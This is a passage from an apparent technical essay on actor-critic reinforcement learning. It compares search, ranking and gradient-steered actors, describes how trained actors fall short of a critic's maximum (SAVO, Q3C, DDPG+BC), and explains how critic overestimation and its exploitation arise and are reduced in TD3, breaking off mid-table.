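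In the second experiment, the researchers trained an iterative actor on HalfCheetah with ordinary critics, then connected it to the value estimate of another agent, which had learned a model of the environment. That agent computes its estimate by predicting two steps ahead with the model and adding the critics' scores for what follows. Without further training, the transferred actor performed as well as that agent. The network had evidently learned to use the slope rather than just memorizing good actions.

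This was an easy version of the test because both value estimates predicted the same reward on the same robot, so they probably agreed about most good actions. In the two-state example, by contrast, the new critic reversed the target. Evidence about new tasks comes from later systems.

### Four designs, from no critic to full search

Designs differ in how much the critic affects each decision. A single-pass actor chooses an action without using the critic. Other actors propose several actions, and the critic's scores are used to select one. An iterative actor adjusts its action step by step using the critic's gradient. A full search has no actor, so the critic's scores alone determine the action.

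The two-state example shows how these designs respond to the new critic. Suppose the ranking design adds noise to the old actor's output in state 2 and proposes 3.1, 3.6 and 4.1. Suppose also that the iterative actor starts from 3.6 and takes five steps, each a quarter of the critic's slope.

| Design | Role of the critic in the decision | Action in state 2 (best: −4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass actor | None | 3.6 | 57.76 |
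| Ranked proposals | Picks one of the actor's proposals | 3.1 | 50.41 |
| Iterative actor | Supplies a slope at each step | −3.76 | 0.06 |
| Full search | Scores actions across the whole range | −4 | 0 |

Ranking responds immediately to a change in the critic, but it can only choose from what the actor proposes. Even a thousand proposals would help little if they were all near 3.6. The number of critic calls is therefore a poor guide to how closely a design follows the critic.

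The best-known example of full search is a robot-grasping system. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, rejected the usual approach of training "a second network that amortizes the maximization", because such methods are notoriously unstable. Their critic takes a camera image and a gripper command and estimates the chance of a successful grasp. To choose a command, the program uses the cross-entropy method:

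1. Draw 64 commands at random and score each with the critic.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the six with the highest scores.
3. Draw 64 new commands from that distribution, score them, and use the best results to choose the command.

This search requires 128 critic scores per decision. Training uses the same search to look for the best next action for every critic target, and the team ran 1,000 parallel jobs for this. The method is practical partly because a command has only a few numbers, such as those for the gripper's movement and rotation. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe it as only moderately robust to local optima even in problems with few dimensions, so "full search" may miss the critic's maximum.

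After training on about 580,000 recorded grasps and 28,000 more collected with the latest policy, the robots succeeded in 96 percent of attempts on objects they had never handled, compared with 78 percent for an earlier system. The result shows that an agent can perform a demanding real task without an actor. It doesn't isolate the benefit of search, because the earlier system chose each movement only for the success of the next grasp and couldn't control when the gripper opened and closed.

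### Recent systems that rank proposals

Many recent systems keep a critic at deployment because their policies are too large or awkward to train against one. These policies learn by imitation and generate varied actions, so the critic can choose among several samples. In robotics, each sample is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of movements.

*DiVeR* (2026) uses this design for robot policies that follow written instructions. The policy samples N chunks, a learned verifier scores each one, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring chunk. *Best-of-Q* (2026) does the same with agents built on vision-language models. At each step, the model proposes three actions, a small network estimates the future reward of each, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN selects actions the same way, except that its list of actions doesn't come from a model.

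*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which trains a selector for a fixed robot policy, points out that sampling more actions helps only if the system can identify the one most likely to advance the task.

### Steering a policy with the critic's slope

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, compared ranking, gradient steps and trained actors using the same critic for all of them. Their own method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), works with flow policies, which start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. At each step, the program

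1. estimates the finished action by taking one large step in the direction the policy is moving,
2. computes the critic's slope at that estimate, and
3. adds a multiple of the slope to the policy's next small step.

The critic never evaluates half-finished actions, which it hasn't trained on. A fixed formula adds the slope, so the policy can train by imitation without a critic. The actor of Marino and colleagues, by contrast, learns how to use the slope.

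On 20 simulated manipulation tasks, QGF outperformed the earlier methods that use a critic only at deployment, and did slightly better than the best method that trains an actor to maximize the critic. Picking the best of four samples did worse than QGF and picking the best of 16 did slightly better, but ranking samples took far more computation because the policy has to generate each one in full. Generating four samples with QGF and picking the best matched the best of 16 with less computation.

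The same paper also varied the critic while keeping the policy fixed. Critics trained on half or a quarter of the data led to worse performance on some tasks. With the critic fixed instead, policies trained on less data did about as well as before. Guidance from a better critic, trained by a different method, raised performance well above the original result and above that of the actor trained with the better critic. In these experiments, performance depended more on the critic than on the policy, as one would expect of a system that optimizes the critic's score as it acts.

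*QPILOTS* (2026) steers flow policies in a similar way. One reason it gives is that a policy tuned to a critic has to be retrained whenever the critic changes. The paper's most relevant experiment used π0.5, a pretrained robot-control model with billions of parameters, on six simulated tasks where the model originally succeeded 5 to 50 percent of the time. The model's weights stayed fixed while a critic learned from the robot's attempts. The simpler of the method's two versions improved on the unguided model in all six tasks and was the best method tested in five. Using the same critic to pick the best of five samples helped much less.

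On a separate benchmark of 50 tasks, the other version averaged a 90 percent success rate, compared with 85 percent for the best method that fine-tunes its policy. This result is weaker evidence about changed critics, because the policy also kept training on new data. Also, the figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper.

### A new critic for every task

The closest thing to a full-scale changed-critic test is an experiment by Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ABI*. They first train a network, without any rewards, to predict which kinds of states will follow an action chunk. When someone specifies a new task, the program looks up the rewards of a set of stored states and fits a list of weights, z, to them. The critic's score for a chunk is then

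score = (predicted features of the states that follow) · z

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For tasks with rewards at many states, changing the task only means calculating a new z. Neither the prediction network nor the policy needs a gradient update.

The policy had learned to imitate varied recorded behaviour and had no information about the task. Its average return on a set of simulated movement tasks was 58.4, which rose to 655.2 when it was given a critic for each task. On a second benchmark, success rose from 3.0 to 38.6 percent. Across the four simulated bodies in the first set, the average return was about 573 when picking the best of 16 samples, 630 when using the critic's gradient for guidance, and 655 when doing both. The order is the same as in the two-state example, although picking the best sample did much better here because the imitation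 policy's samples were varied enough to include some useful actions.

The critic predicts what would happen if the robot continued with the behaviour in the data after the chunk, but the robot will continue with the guided policy. Yao and colleagues prove that the critic can still rank two chunks correctly if their scores differ by enough. An error that raises every candidate's score equally does not affect the choice, so only variation in the errors between candidates matters. This includes variation in how much the outcomes of the two ways of continuing would differ.

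However, single-pass actors that received a description of the task as an input did just as well in this comparison, and the best of them averaged 661.2. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) describes another such policy, which combines several learned behaviours using coefficients that depend on the state and the goal. A new goal changes the coefficients in a single forward pass, with no weight updates.

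Actors that amortize over tasks as well as states can follow a new objective without searching, if it is described to them and resembles those in training. A quick change of behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a system is searching. To find out whether an actor consults a critic when it acts, a tester would have to change the critic and leave the task description the same.

### When following the new critic makes things worse

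A system can pass the changed-critic test and still perform badly. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) studied actors that must stay fixed when the objective changes, for instance because a regulator has approved them. They trained actors by imitation on four simulated robot datasets, then changed the relative importance of speed, low effort and staying upright. One of their methods moved the actor's output one step along the gradient of a critic for the new objective.

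This step beat the unchanged actor in only 3 of 12 combinations of robot and objective, and scored more than 100 points below it in 7. The critic was reliable for actions like those in the data, but the step often produced actions unlike them, and some of the robots fell over. The actors responded to the new critic, but doing so lowered the return on the objective that the critic was supposed to represent.

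Zhou and colleagues saw a related failure when they took the critic's slope at the half-finished action. The critic scored the resulting actions higher than those from any other method, including picking the best of many samples, but they performed poorly in the environment and were the least like those in the data. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the method was exploiting the critic's errors.

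In the argument about ActorCriticBot, the optimist dismissed the critic's errors about counterfeit money because no update would use them. This reasoning applies only to an actor that doesn't use the critic when it acts. An iterative actor in an unfamiliar state uses the critic's gradient there, however unreliable it may be. Using the critic only to rank an imitation policy's proposals is safer, because the policy, like the picture generator in the optimist's analogy, will rarely propose anything very strange. QGF's success suggests that gradients can also work well if the policy keeps actions fairly close to the data.

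### Which designs count as optimizers

The views described earlier differ on where the boundary falls in this sequence. The classifications below apply to the whole decision-making system, including any critic it uses.

| Design | Searches, by the 2019 definition | Millidge's terms | Steers, on Demski's control view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass actor | No, unless it has learned a search of its own | Amortized | Yes, if it reliably brings about an outcome |
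| Ranked proposals | Yes, over a few options | Amortized proposals, direct choice | Same condition |
| Iterative actor | Yes, by improving one action repeatedly | A learned update, run afresh in each state | Same condition |
| Full search | Yes | Direct, using a learned critic | Same condition |

The iterative actor can be classed as a search even though it never holds several finished candidates at once. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and it also uses a slope to move from one candidate to a better one. A stricter definition might exclude the network of Marino and colleagues because it doesn't check whether each change is an improvement. But the critic's slope still determines where the action goes, as the transfer to a new value estimate showed.

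On the control view, a system doesn't become an optimizer by consulting a critic or getting high scores from it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the method that exploited the critic was the strongest maximizer but one of the weaker controllers. A single-pass actor that keeps a robot upright is steering well, and it will still do so after someone installs a critic that gives higher scores for lying down.

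Systems along the sequence differ in how easily someone can give them a new target, which Alex Flint had treated as a separate property of optimizing systems. In *ABI*, a new list of weights is enough to redirect the same policy to a different goal, which can help or do harm. A single-pass actor with no task input adapts more slowly because it needs retraining, but a faulty new critic can't affect its behaviour until then.

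## Where trained actors fall short of the critic's maximum

Even with a fixed critic, a trained actor may not output the action the critic scores highest. Some accounts assume it does. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), for example, derives DDPG by treating the actor as a network that "always outputs a maximizer". Measuring how far real actors fall short is a second way to test whether they optimize the critic's score.

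Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, measure the shortfall by what amounts to the amortization gap, the critic's highest score in a state minus its score for the actor's action. (The paper's formula prints "arg max" where it means "max".)

### Capacity, shared weights and a moving critic

Sometimes no setting of the actor's weights produces the best action in every state. The straight-line actor in the two-state example had this problem. Larger networks mostly solve it, but *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025), a paper about managing financial risk with neural networks, points out that typical networks approximate continuous functions and aren't expressive enough for policies that jump. Suppose a robot heading for a post should steer hard left if the post is slightly to its right, and hard right if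 the post is slightly to its left. A continuous actor has to steer nearly straight ahead for some range of positions in between, and a bigger network can only narrow that range.

Even if good weights exist, training may not find them, because every update changes the actions in many states at once. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) gives an example with two states, left and right, and a policy with one parameter θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. Moving between the states has a cost of 2, staying left has a cost of 1 per step, and staying right has no cost. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agent starts on the left 60 percent of the time. Always choosing right has an expected cost of 1.2, compared with 5.4 for always choosing left. But as θ rises from 0, the expected cost climbs to about 6.7 at θ ≈ 0.32, so gradient descent from any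 lower value ends at "always left". The cost climbs because an agent that nearly always chooses left usually comes straight back after crossing to the right, and incurs a cost of 2 each way. With a separate parameter for each state, the agent would first learn to stay on the right and then learn to go there. The example uses real costs instead of a critic's scores, but a DDPG actor also shares weights between states.

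A third cause is that the critic keeps changing during training. Suppose each update closes 1 percent of the distance between the actor's output and the critic's best action, and the best action moves by 0.01 per update in a constant direction. The actor will eventually trail the best action by about 1. In *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms*, Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues (2024) note that a higher learning rate can't turn a gradient step into a full maximization, and that repeating the step on one batch overfits the actor to that batch.

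However, changing the actor slowly can help keep training stable, because the critic's highest scores are often overestimates. Oren and colleagues therefore kept the slow actor but used a greedier policy to compute the critic's targets. They applied this to SAC and to TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and updates the actor less often. The modified versions matched or significantly improved on the original algorithms in every environment tested. Some of an actor's shortfall during training is thus worth accepting for stability, and this part should shrink as the critic settles.

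### Local maxima in the critic's score

A fourth cause, local maxima in the critic, can persist even with a fixed critic, a large network and unlimited training. Suppose the critic's score for action a in some state is the higher of 1 − a² and 3 − (a − 4)². The score has a peak of 1 at a = 0 and a peak of 3 at a = 4, with a dip at a = 1.75. An actor that starts at a = 1 and follows the gradient uphill moves to a = 0 and stays there, with a score 2 points below the maximum.

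*Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) reports a similar failure on a continuous-time control problem. The critic came close to the true values, with a mean squared error of about 0.0005, but the actor settled at a local optimum far from the best control, with an error of about 3.35. In one run, the actor and critic came extremely close to the true solution and then drifted away.

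Jain and colleagues explain why local optima in the critic's score are more serious than those met in training a neural network's weights, which usually do little harm. A network has so many weights that some direction usually leads out of an apparent trap, and adding more weights tends to create more good solutions. The critic's peaks lie in the space of actions, which may have only three dimensions, and their shape depends on the task, so making the actor larger doesn't remove them. When the actor's action for a state is at a local peak, the critic's slope is zero, and that state contributes nothing to the gradient for any of the actor's weights.

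An actor can still escape by luck, because updates for other states change the same weights and may push its output across the dip. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) suggests that the randomness of reinforcement learning could explain why policies avoid poor local minima in practice. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* also exempts the deterministic policy gradient from its warnings about local optima, and stresses the importance of noise in exploration. But in DDPG, exploration noise only affects the data. It can help the critic learn about a higher peak, but the actor still follows the slope at its own output.

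### Several actors and a flattened critic

Jain and colleagues designed an actor called Successive Actors for Value Optimization (SAVO) to get past local peaks. In the two-peak example, it would work as follows.

1. The first actor trains on the critic as usual and outputs 0, which scores 1.
2. The program defines a surrogate score that raises everything below 1 to exactly 1. The lower peak disappears, and only actions between about 2.6 and 5.4 stand out.
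3. A second actor, which receives the first actor's output as an input, trains on the surrogate. A third trains on another surrogate, flattened at the best score found by the first two.
4. The critic scores all the proposals, and the agent takes the best one.

In general, the surrogate for actor i is

surrogate(s, a) = max{ Q(s, a), highest Q-value among the earlier actors' actions }

Jain and colleagues prove that the number of local optima never increases from one surrogate to the next. But if the second actor starts at 1, the flattened surrogate gives it no slope to follow. SAVO therefore trains a network to approximate each surrogate smoothly. Training fits the network at the agent's chosen action and at the actor's own proposal, which tends to make the approximation slope toward high scores.

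The final choice guarantees that the critic never scores SAVO's action below the first actor's. Like some other designs, SAVO ranks proposals when it acts, but it trains them to improve on one another instead of drawing them at random.

The main comparison covered seven tasks, with ten random seeds each. Four were simulated robots with restricted actions: Hopper, Walker2D, and a single and a double inverted pendulum. Only actions inside randomly placed spheres worked normally. The simulator replaced any other action with zero torque for Hopper and Walker2D, and with a push to the left for the pendulums, because doing nothing is often the best action for a pendulum. The other three tasks were a grid world in which the agent must choose the right tool to clear each mine, and two recommender systems, one simulated and one based on real film ratings. In these tasks, the actor outputs a point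 in a continuous space and the program carries out the nearest available action, so the critic's score has many separate peaks.

SAVO did better overall than a single TD3 actor, a single actor with extra samples around its output, an ensemble of actors, and two methods that train an actor toward the best of its own samples. It also beat the cross-entropy method while scoring only about three actions per decision. Each agent learned its own critic, so the differences in return don't directly show which method came closest to a given critic's maximum.

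In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a SAVO agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removed all but the first actor while keeping the critic fixed. Performance dropped significantly, although the first actor had trained on the same critic throughout. They concluded that a single actor can't reliably find the best actions even when the critic is good. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that actors get stuck on local peaks, but that may not explain the whole drop. The first actor's worse choices also lead to states that the full agent rarely visited, where the agent had less training.

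Two other explanations had weaker support. Periodically resetting the TD3 networks to undo harmful effects of early training didn't help in the grid world. Using a stochastic actor didn't solve the problem either, since SAC beat TD3 on some restricted tasks and lost to it on others.

The extra actors slow down inference. In one comparison on simulated robots, adding actors raised the average return from 1,108 to 3,517 but also increased inference time from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds. Memory use hardly changed.

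A single actor was enough on the ordinary versions of the robot tasks, where TD3 and most other baselines reached optimal performance and SAVO gained almost nothing. A plot of the critic's scores for ordinary Hopper showed one large region of good actions with a clear path to it, while restricted Hopper had many separate peaks. The restrictions were designed to create this problem, so they don't show how common it is. More natural evidence comes from three tasks with a simulated human-like hand, including opening a door and hammering a nail, where SAVO learned faster than TD3. Jain and colleagues think nearby actions in these tasks often have very different results, such as grasping an object or dropping it.

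### Critics with a maximum that is easy to find

Another solution is to change the critic so that it needs no actor. Earlier methods made the critic's score a quadratic function of the action, whose maximum can be calculated with a formula, but few tasks have scores of that shape.

Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, revived a more flexible idea from 1993. For each state, their method, Q3C, generates a set of actions called control points, often 20, and gives each a score. The score of any other action is a weighted average:

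Q(s, a) = sum of (score of point i × weight of point i) / sum of weights

weight of point i = 1 / (squared distance from a to point i + c × (top score − score of point i))

Each action's score is an average of the control points' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The program can therefore find the critic's maximum by comparing only the control points' scores, much as DQN compares the scores of discrete actions.

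Jain and colleagues had dismissed critics of this kind as too inexpressive for complex tasks. Korkmaz and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, prove that with enough control points the formula can approximate any continuous score as closely as desired. They compared Q3C with TD3 on ordinary and restricted tasks, again with ten seeds. Two of the three restricted tasks had tighter restrictions than in the SAVO experiments.

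| Task | Average return, TD3 | Average return, Q3C |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 | 9,469 |
| Ant | 5,168 | 3,698 |
| Inverted pendulum, restricted | 783 | 1,000 |
| Hopper, restricted | 1,407 | 1,974 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted | 2,277 | 4,358 |

As in the SAVO results, the actor does about as well on ordinary tasks but worse on restricted ones. Results varied a lot between seeds, though, and on restricted HalfCheetah the older quadratic critic scored 4,867, slightly better than Q3C. Q3C also still has to propose good actions, because the part of the network that generates control points must learn to place one near the best action, as an actor would. The amortization gap is zero by construction, but only relative to a critic that may itself have missed a peak.

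### Getting a policy out of a learned critic

A shortfall in the critic's score matters in practice only if it lowers performance. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, studied how much agents lose between the critic and the policy in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed dataset. They used critics whose training doesn't involve the actor, so they could derive several policies from the same critic. They compared three methods:

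- Weighted imitation copies recorded actions, but gives more weight to those with higher scores. The weight is exp(α × advantage), where the advantage is the action's score minus the value of the state.
- DDPG+BC follows the critic's slope, as DDPG does, with an added term that favors recorded actions. BC stands for behavioral cloning.
- Sampling lets the critic pick among an imitation policy's proposals.

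In 15,488 training runs across eight environments, DDPG+BC did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. On a simulated walking robot with one type of critic, weighted imitation scored 99, sampling 140 and DDPG+BC 191. The choice among these methods often affected performance more than the choice of critic. One exception was a maze with sparse rewards, where learning a good critic was the harder part.

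Weighted imitation leaves much of what the critic has learned unused. It can only output blends of recorded actions, while an actor that follows the critic's gradient can go somewhat beyond them. The policy may also overfit to a few heavily weighted examples. With α = 1, an action with an advantage of 10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an advantage of 2.

DDPG+BC does better but, by design, does not reach the critic's maximum. Suppose the critic's score is −(a − 4)², the recorded action is 0, and training subtracts a penalty of a². A perfectly trained actor then outputs 2, which scores 4 points below the critic's maximum. The penalty is there because the critic may be wrong about actions far from the data. An amortization gap in such an actor therefore does not necessarily mean that training failed.

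To test how well policies handle new states, Park and colleagues also let agents trained offline continue learning from new experience on six tasks, and measured the error between the agents' actions and an expert's. In many environments, the error fell in states the agents themselves visited but stayed flat in states from the dataset. Apparently, the policies had already learned about as much as they could from the dataset's states and were weakest in unfamiliar ones. The two-weight actor in the worked example had the same weakness. The error is an imperfect measure, though, because an action can differ from the expert's and be just as good.

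Moving the actor's output one step up the critic's gradient at each decision improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested. Training the actor further on the states it met, with the critic frozen, also helped. Marino and colleagues found no such benefit from extra gradient steps, perhaps because their agents had collected their own data and so trained on most of the states they later met.

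Later work complicates the recommendation to use DDPG+BC. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained the actor only by imitation, then used the critic to select among actions sampled from it. Across 30 tasks, this raised the average success rate from 47.89 to 68.49 percent with one common type of critic. Sampling usually did worse than DDPG+BC in the 2024 experiments, but those used simple Gaussian imitation policies, while Lin and colleagues used flow policies, which can produce a wider variety of plausible actions.

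A better way of extracting a policy from the critic can't make up for a poor critic, either. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used more expressive policies and up to a billion recorded steps per task, but none of four standard methods solved all four of their hardest tasks. They found that errors in bootstrapped targets build up over long tasks. Methods that shortened the chain of estimates scaled much better.

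### More expressive actors

Unlike a Gaussian actor, a flow policy can cover several distant peaks, but it is hard to train on a critic. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) describes backpropagating the critic's gradient through all of a flow policy's steps as compute-intensive and notoriously unstable.

Flow Q-Learning, which *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in detail, avoids this by training two policies. A flow policy learns to imitate the data. A separate single-pass actor takes the state and some random noise z, and its loss is

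−Q(s, μ(s, z)) + α × (squared distance from μ(s, z) to the flow policy's action for the same z)

Different values of z can lead to different actions, so one forward pass is enough to produce varied behaviour, but a single-pass network may not reproduce everything the flow policy can do.

*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (Li and Levine, 2026) keeps the multi-step policy. Its method, QAM, computes the critic's slope at the finished action, then carries it backward through the imitation policy instead of the policy being trained. This gives the trained policy a separate target for each step and avoids the unstable calculation. On 50 simulated tasks, QAM averaged 44 and its best variant 46, compared with 36 for Flow Q-Learning. A flow policy trained by weighted imitation, which ignores the critic's slope, scored 8.

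A plain Gaussian actor scored 40, ahead of most of the flow-based methods. It was worse at manipulating objects but often better at locomotion, scoring 57 in the largest ant maze, where QAM scored 18. A more expressive policy helps on some tasks, but how well the policy uses the critic's gradient seems to matter at least as much.

An expressive actor isn't necessarily a better maximizer. If QAM's training converges, the probability of an action is proportional to

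(its probability under the imitation policy) × exp(τ × its score)

where τ sets how strongly the critic counts. In the two-peak example, if the imitation policy favors both peaks equally and τ = 1, the policy picks actions near the higher peak about 7.4 times as often as actions near the lower one. It still chooses the lower peak about 12 percent of the time.

### Is the actor an argmax?

Calling the actor an argmax is a reasonable approximation on tasks like ordinary Hopper, where one actor performs as well as several and Marino and colleagues measured small gaps between the actor and the critic's maximum. It is misleading where the critic's score has several separate peaks, because the actor can settle on a lower one even in states it trained on thousands of times. In the argument about ActorCriticBot, the pessimist reasoned about an actor trained to minimal loss, but gradient ascent may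 never produce that actor.

Training moves the actor toward actions that small changes wouldn't improve, according to the current critic and any penalty for leaving the data, but these may not be the critic's highest-scoring actions. This description is most accurate in states that training covers well. Of the methods here, SAVO and Q3C do best when the critic has many peaks, but both compare the scores of several actions at every decision, which a single-pass actor was meant to avoid.

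## How actor errors and critic errors combine

How much real reward an agent loses depends on the errors of both its actor and its critic, but the loss isn't simply the sum of the two. An actor that gets better at maximizing its critic's score can earn less real reward, because it also gets better at finding actions that the critic scores too highly.

### Three parts of the true loss

Take a single state and hold the agent's later behaviour fixed. Let q(a) be the true value of an action and Q(a) the critic's score for it. Let b be the action with the highest true value and m the action that the actor outputs. The agent loses q(b) − q(m). Adding and subtracting the critic's scores splits this loss into three terms:

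q(b) − q(m) = [q(b) − Q(b)] + [Q(b) − Q(m)] + [Q(m) − q(m)]

The first term is how much the critic underestimates the value of the best action. The middle term is the critic's score for the best action minus its score for the actor's action. The last term is how much the critic overestimates the value of the actor's action.

A better maximizer raises Q(m), which shrinks the middle term but can enlarge the last term by more. The middle term differs slightly from the amortization gap, which compares m with the critic's maximum instead of with b. Unlike the gap, the middle term can be negative, and it is whenever the critic assigns the actor's action a higher value than the best action.

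If the critic is never wrong by more than ε, the first and last terms are each at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε plus the amortization gap. Closing the gap always improves this guarantee but can still increase the actual loss. The ε must bound the critic's error on every action, including actions that nobody has tried.

Whether better maximization helps depends on the type of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the score is the true value plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, options with a score of x have an average true value of

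x × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

With equal variances, each extra point of critic score adds half a point of true value on average. Raising Q(m) by 1 then lowers the middle term by 1 and raises the last term by an average of 0.5. The agent's true value is lower than the critic predicts, but better maximization still increases it. Better maximization can be harmful only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as growing larger for actions unlike those in the training data.

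### A false peak in the critic's score

The following invented example has an error of this type. The true value of an action is −a², so the best action is 0. The critic adds a false peak near a = 3:

Q(a) = −a² + 12 exp(−2(a − 3)²)

A full search picks a ≈ 2.88, where the critic's score is about 3.4 but the true value is about −8.3. An actor that uses gradient ascent settles very close to 0, the true best action, if it starts below about 1.83, and climbs the false peak near 2.88 if it starts above that.

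| Action chosen | q(b) − Q(b) | Q(b) − Q(m) | Q(m) − q(m) | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ascent from below, unfinished) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 (ascent from below, finished) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.88 (full search, or ascent from above) | 0 | −3.37 | 11.64 | 8.27 |

The actor at 0 has an amortization gap of 3.37 but loses nothing, while the full search has no gap and loses 8.27. The critic's error does no harm here because the actor fails to maximize the critic fully, much as the optimist in the ActorCriticBot exchange expected. But this protection is unreliable. As with any local peak, updates for other states could push the actor's output past 1.83, and updates for this state would then move it up the false peak.

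Ranking samples protects less against the false peak as the number of samples grows. Suppose a program draws actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and keeps the one with the highest score. It picks an action on the false peak about 12 percent of the time with 16 samples and almost always with 1,000.

An actor that stays at 0 also leaves the flaw in place, because the agent never tries actions near 3 and so never gets the data that would correct the score. If an engineer later uses the same critic to choose among many sampled actions, the agent may find the peak immediately. Good results with a weak actor are therefore poor evidence that a critic will be safe to search more thoroughly.

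The effect of critic errors also depends on how heavily the policy relies on the critic. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) considers policies that multiply an action's original probability by exp(β × the critic's score), so a higher β gives the critic more influence. The paper's bound on how far critic errors can shift the policy grows exponentially with β times the largest error. Suppose two actions are equally good and equally likely at first, but the critic overrates one by 1 point. The policy then picks the overrated action 73 percent of the time with β = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time with β = 5. A low β limits this damage, but it also means the policy improves little even when the critic is right.

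### How an inflated score spreads

Amos warns that a better optimizer can produce a worse policy on the real system, particularly because the critic's training targets are partly computed from its own estimates. An error in the estimate for one state can spread to the states that lead there through bootstrapping.

Suppose the agent can enter the state with the false peak from an earlier state, with γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way. If the actor outputs 2.88 after entering, the critic's target for entering is 0.9 × 3.37 = 3.03, although the true value is 0.9 × (−8.27) = −7.44. If the critic correctly values the alternative at 0, the actor learns to enter the bad state. One step further back, the target for moving toward the bad state is 0.9 × 3.03 = 2.73. The critic can fit these targets exactly while its estimates remain far from the true values.

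Small errors accumulate when a critic is trained by bootstrapping. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that such a critic learns an expected discounted sum in which each future reward is reduced by the error left over at that step. If every step leaves the score 0.1 too high and γ = 0.99, the total overestimate approaches 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

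As in the earlier one-step example, new experience can reverse the process. Once the agent tries 2.88 and receives −8.27, the critic's score for that action starts to fall and the actor moves away from it. Lower targets then spread to earlier states as the inflated ones did. Until that happens, the actor keeps choosing the bad action, and it may move on to another action the critic overrates.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this interaction matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained critics with and without the slowly updated network copies that DDPG uses to compute targets. When the policy stayed fixed, the critic's estimates converged to similar values either way, though they fluctuated more without the copies. When the actor kept learning from the critic, the estimates diverged if the copies updated too quickly. Both cases used bootstrapping, so the divergence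 also required an actor that kept changing in response to the critic's errors.

With a fixed dataset, the actor can still move to an overrated action and the critic can still copy the inflated score into earlier states, but the agent never carries out the action, so no new reward corrects the score. More training can make the actor and critic more consistent with each other without correcting the error. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of offline reinforcement learning, explains that an algorithm often needs pessimism when the data cover only some states and actions. It can subtract an estimate of uncertainty from each score or use a lower bound on the value. When an agent collects its own data, overestimation can help by encouraging exploration, but it can also make the critic's weights explode and leave the network less able to learn.

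### TD3 and its three remedies

Researchers knew long before 2018 that Q-learning overestimates values. As with the grader in Turner's argument, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high even if each score is right on average. A DDPG actor takes small gradient steps instead of choosing the highest-scoring action, so it was less clear that the same problem would arise.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does, under certain conditions. Their argument compares two small updates to the same actor, one along the critic's gradient and one along the gradient of the true value:

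1. The critic's gradient is the direction in which its score rises fastest. For updates of equal length, the actor that follows it therefore gets at least as high a score from the critic as the actor that follows the true gradient.
2. By the same reasoning, the actor that follows the true gradient has at least as high a true value.
3. Suppose the critic doesn't, on average, underestimate the actor that follows the true gradient. Then the critic's score for the actor it trained is at least as high as that actor's true value.

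The proof requires small updates, and the assumption in its third step matters because a critic whose scores are already too low may not overestimate the actor at all. The overestimate from one update may also be tiny, but bootstrapping can turn many small errors into a large one.

To check whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d for a million time steps. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. The critic clearly overestimated the returns on both robots.

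Double DQN reduces overestimation by using one network to choose an action and a slowly updated copy to score it. This works poorly in actor-critic methods because the actor changes so slowly that the network and its copy make similar errors. Training two actors and two critics, with each critic scoring the other's actor, reduced the overestimation but didn't eliminate it. The critics weren't independent, because they learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates.

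TD3, short for "twin delayed DDPG", makes three changes.

1. **The minimum of two critics.** The program scores the next action with the slow copies of two critics and uses the lower score in the target for both. The actor itself follows the gradient of only the first critic.
2. **Delayed actor updates.** The program updates the actor and the slow copies once for every two critic updates. This gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the actor responds to them.
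3. **Smoothed target actions.** The program adds a little random noise to the next action before scoring it, so a narrow peak in the critic's score has less influence on the target. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the program limits it to between −0.5 and 0.5.

Smoothing would lower the false peak in the example only from 12 to about 11. A peak one-fifth as wide would lose more than half its height. But smoothing also flattens real peaks if they are narrow, and Jain and colleagues removed it when they built SAVO on top of TD3.

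Fujimoto and colleagues then removed each change in turn. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. "Retuned DDPG" has TD3's network design and settings but none of the three changes.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
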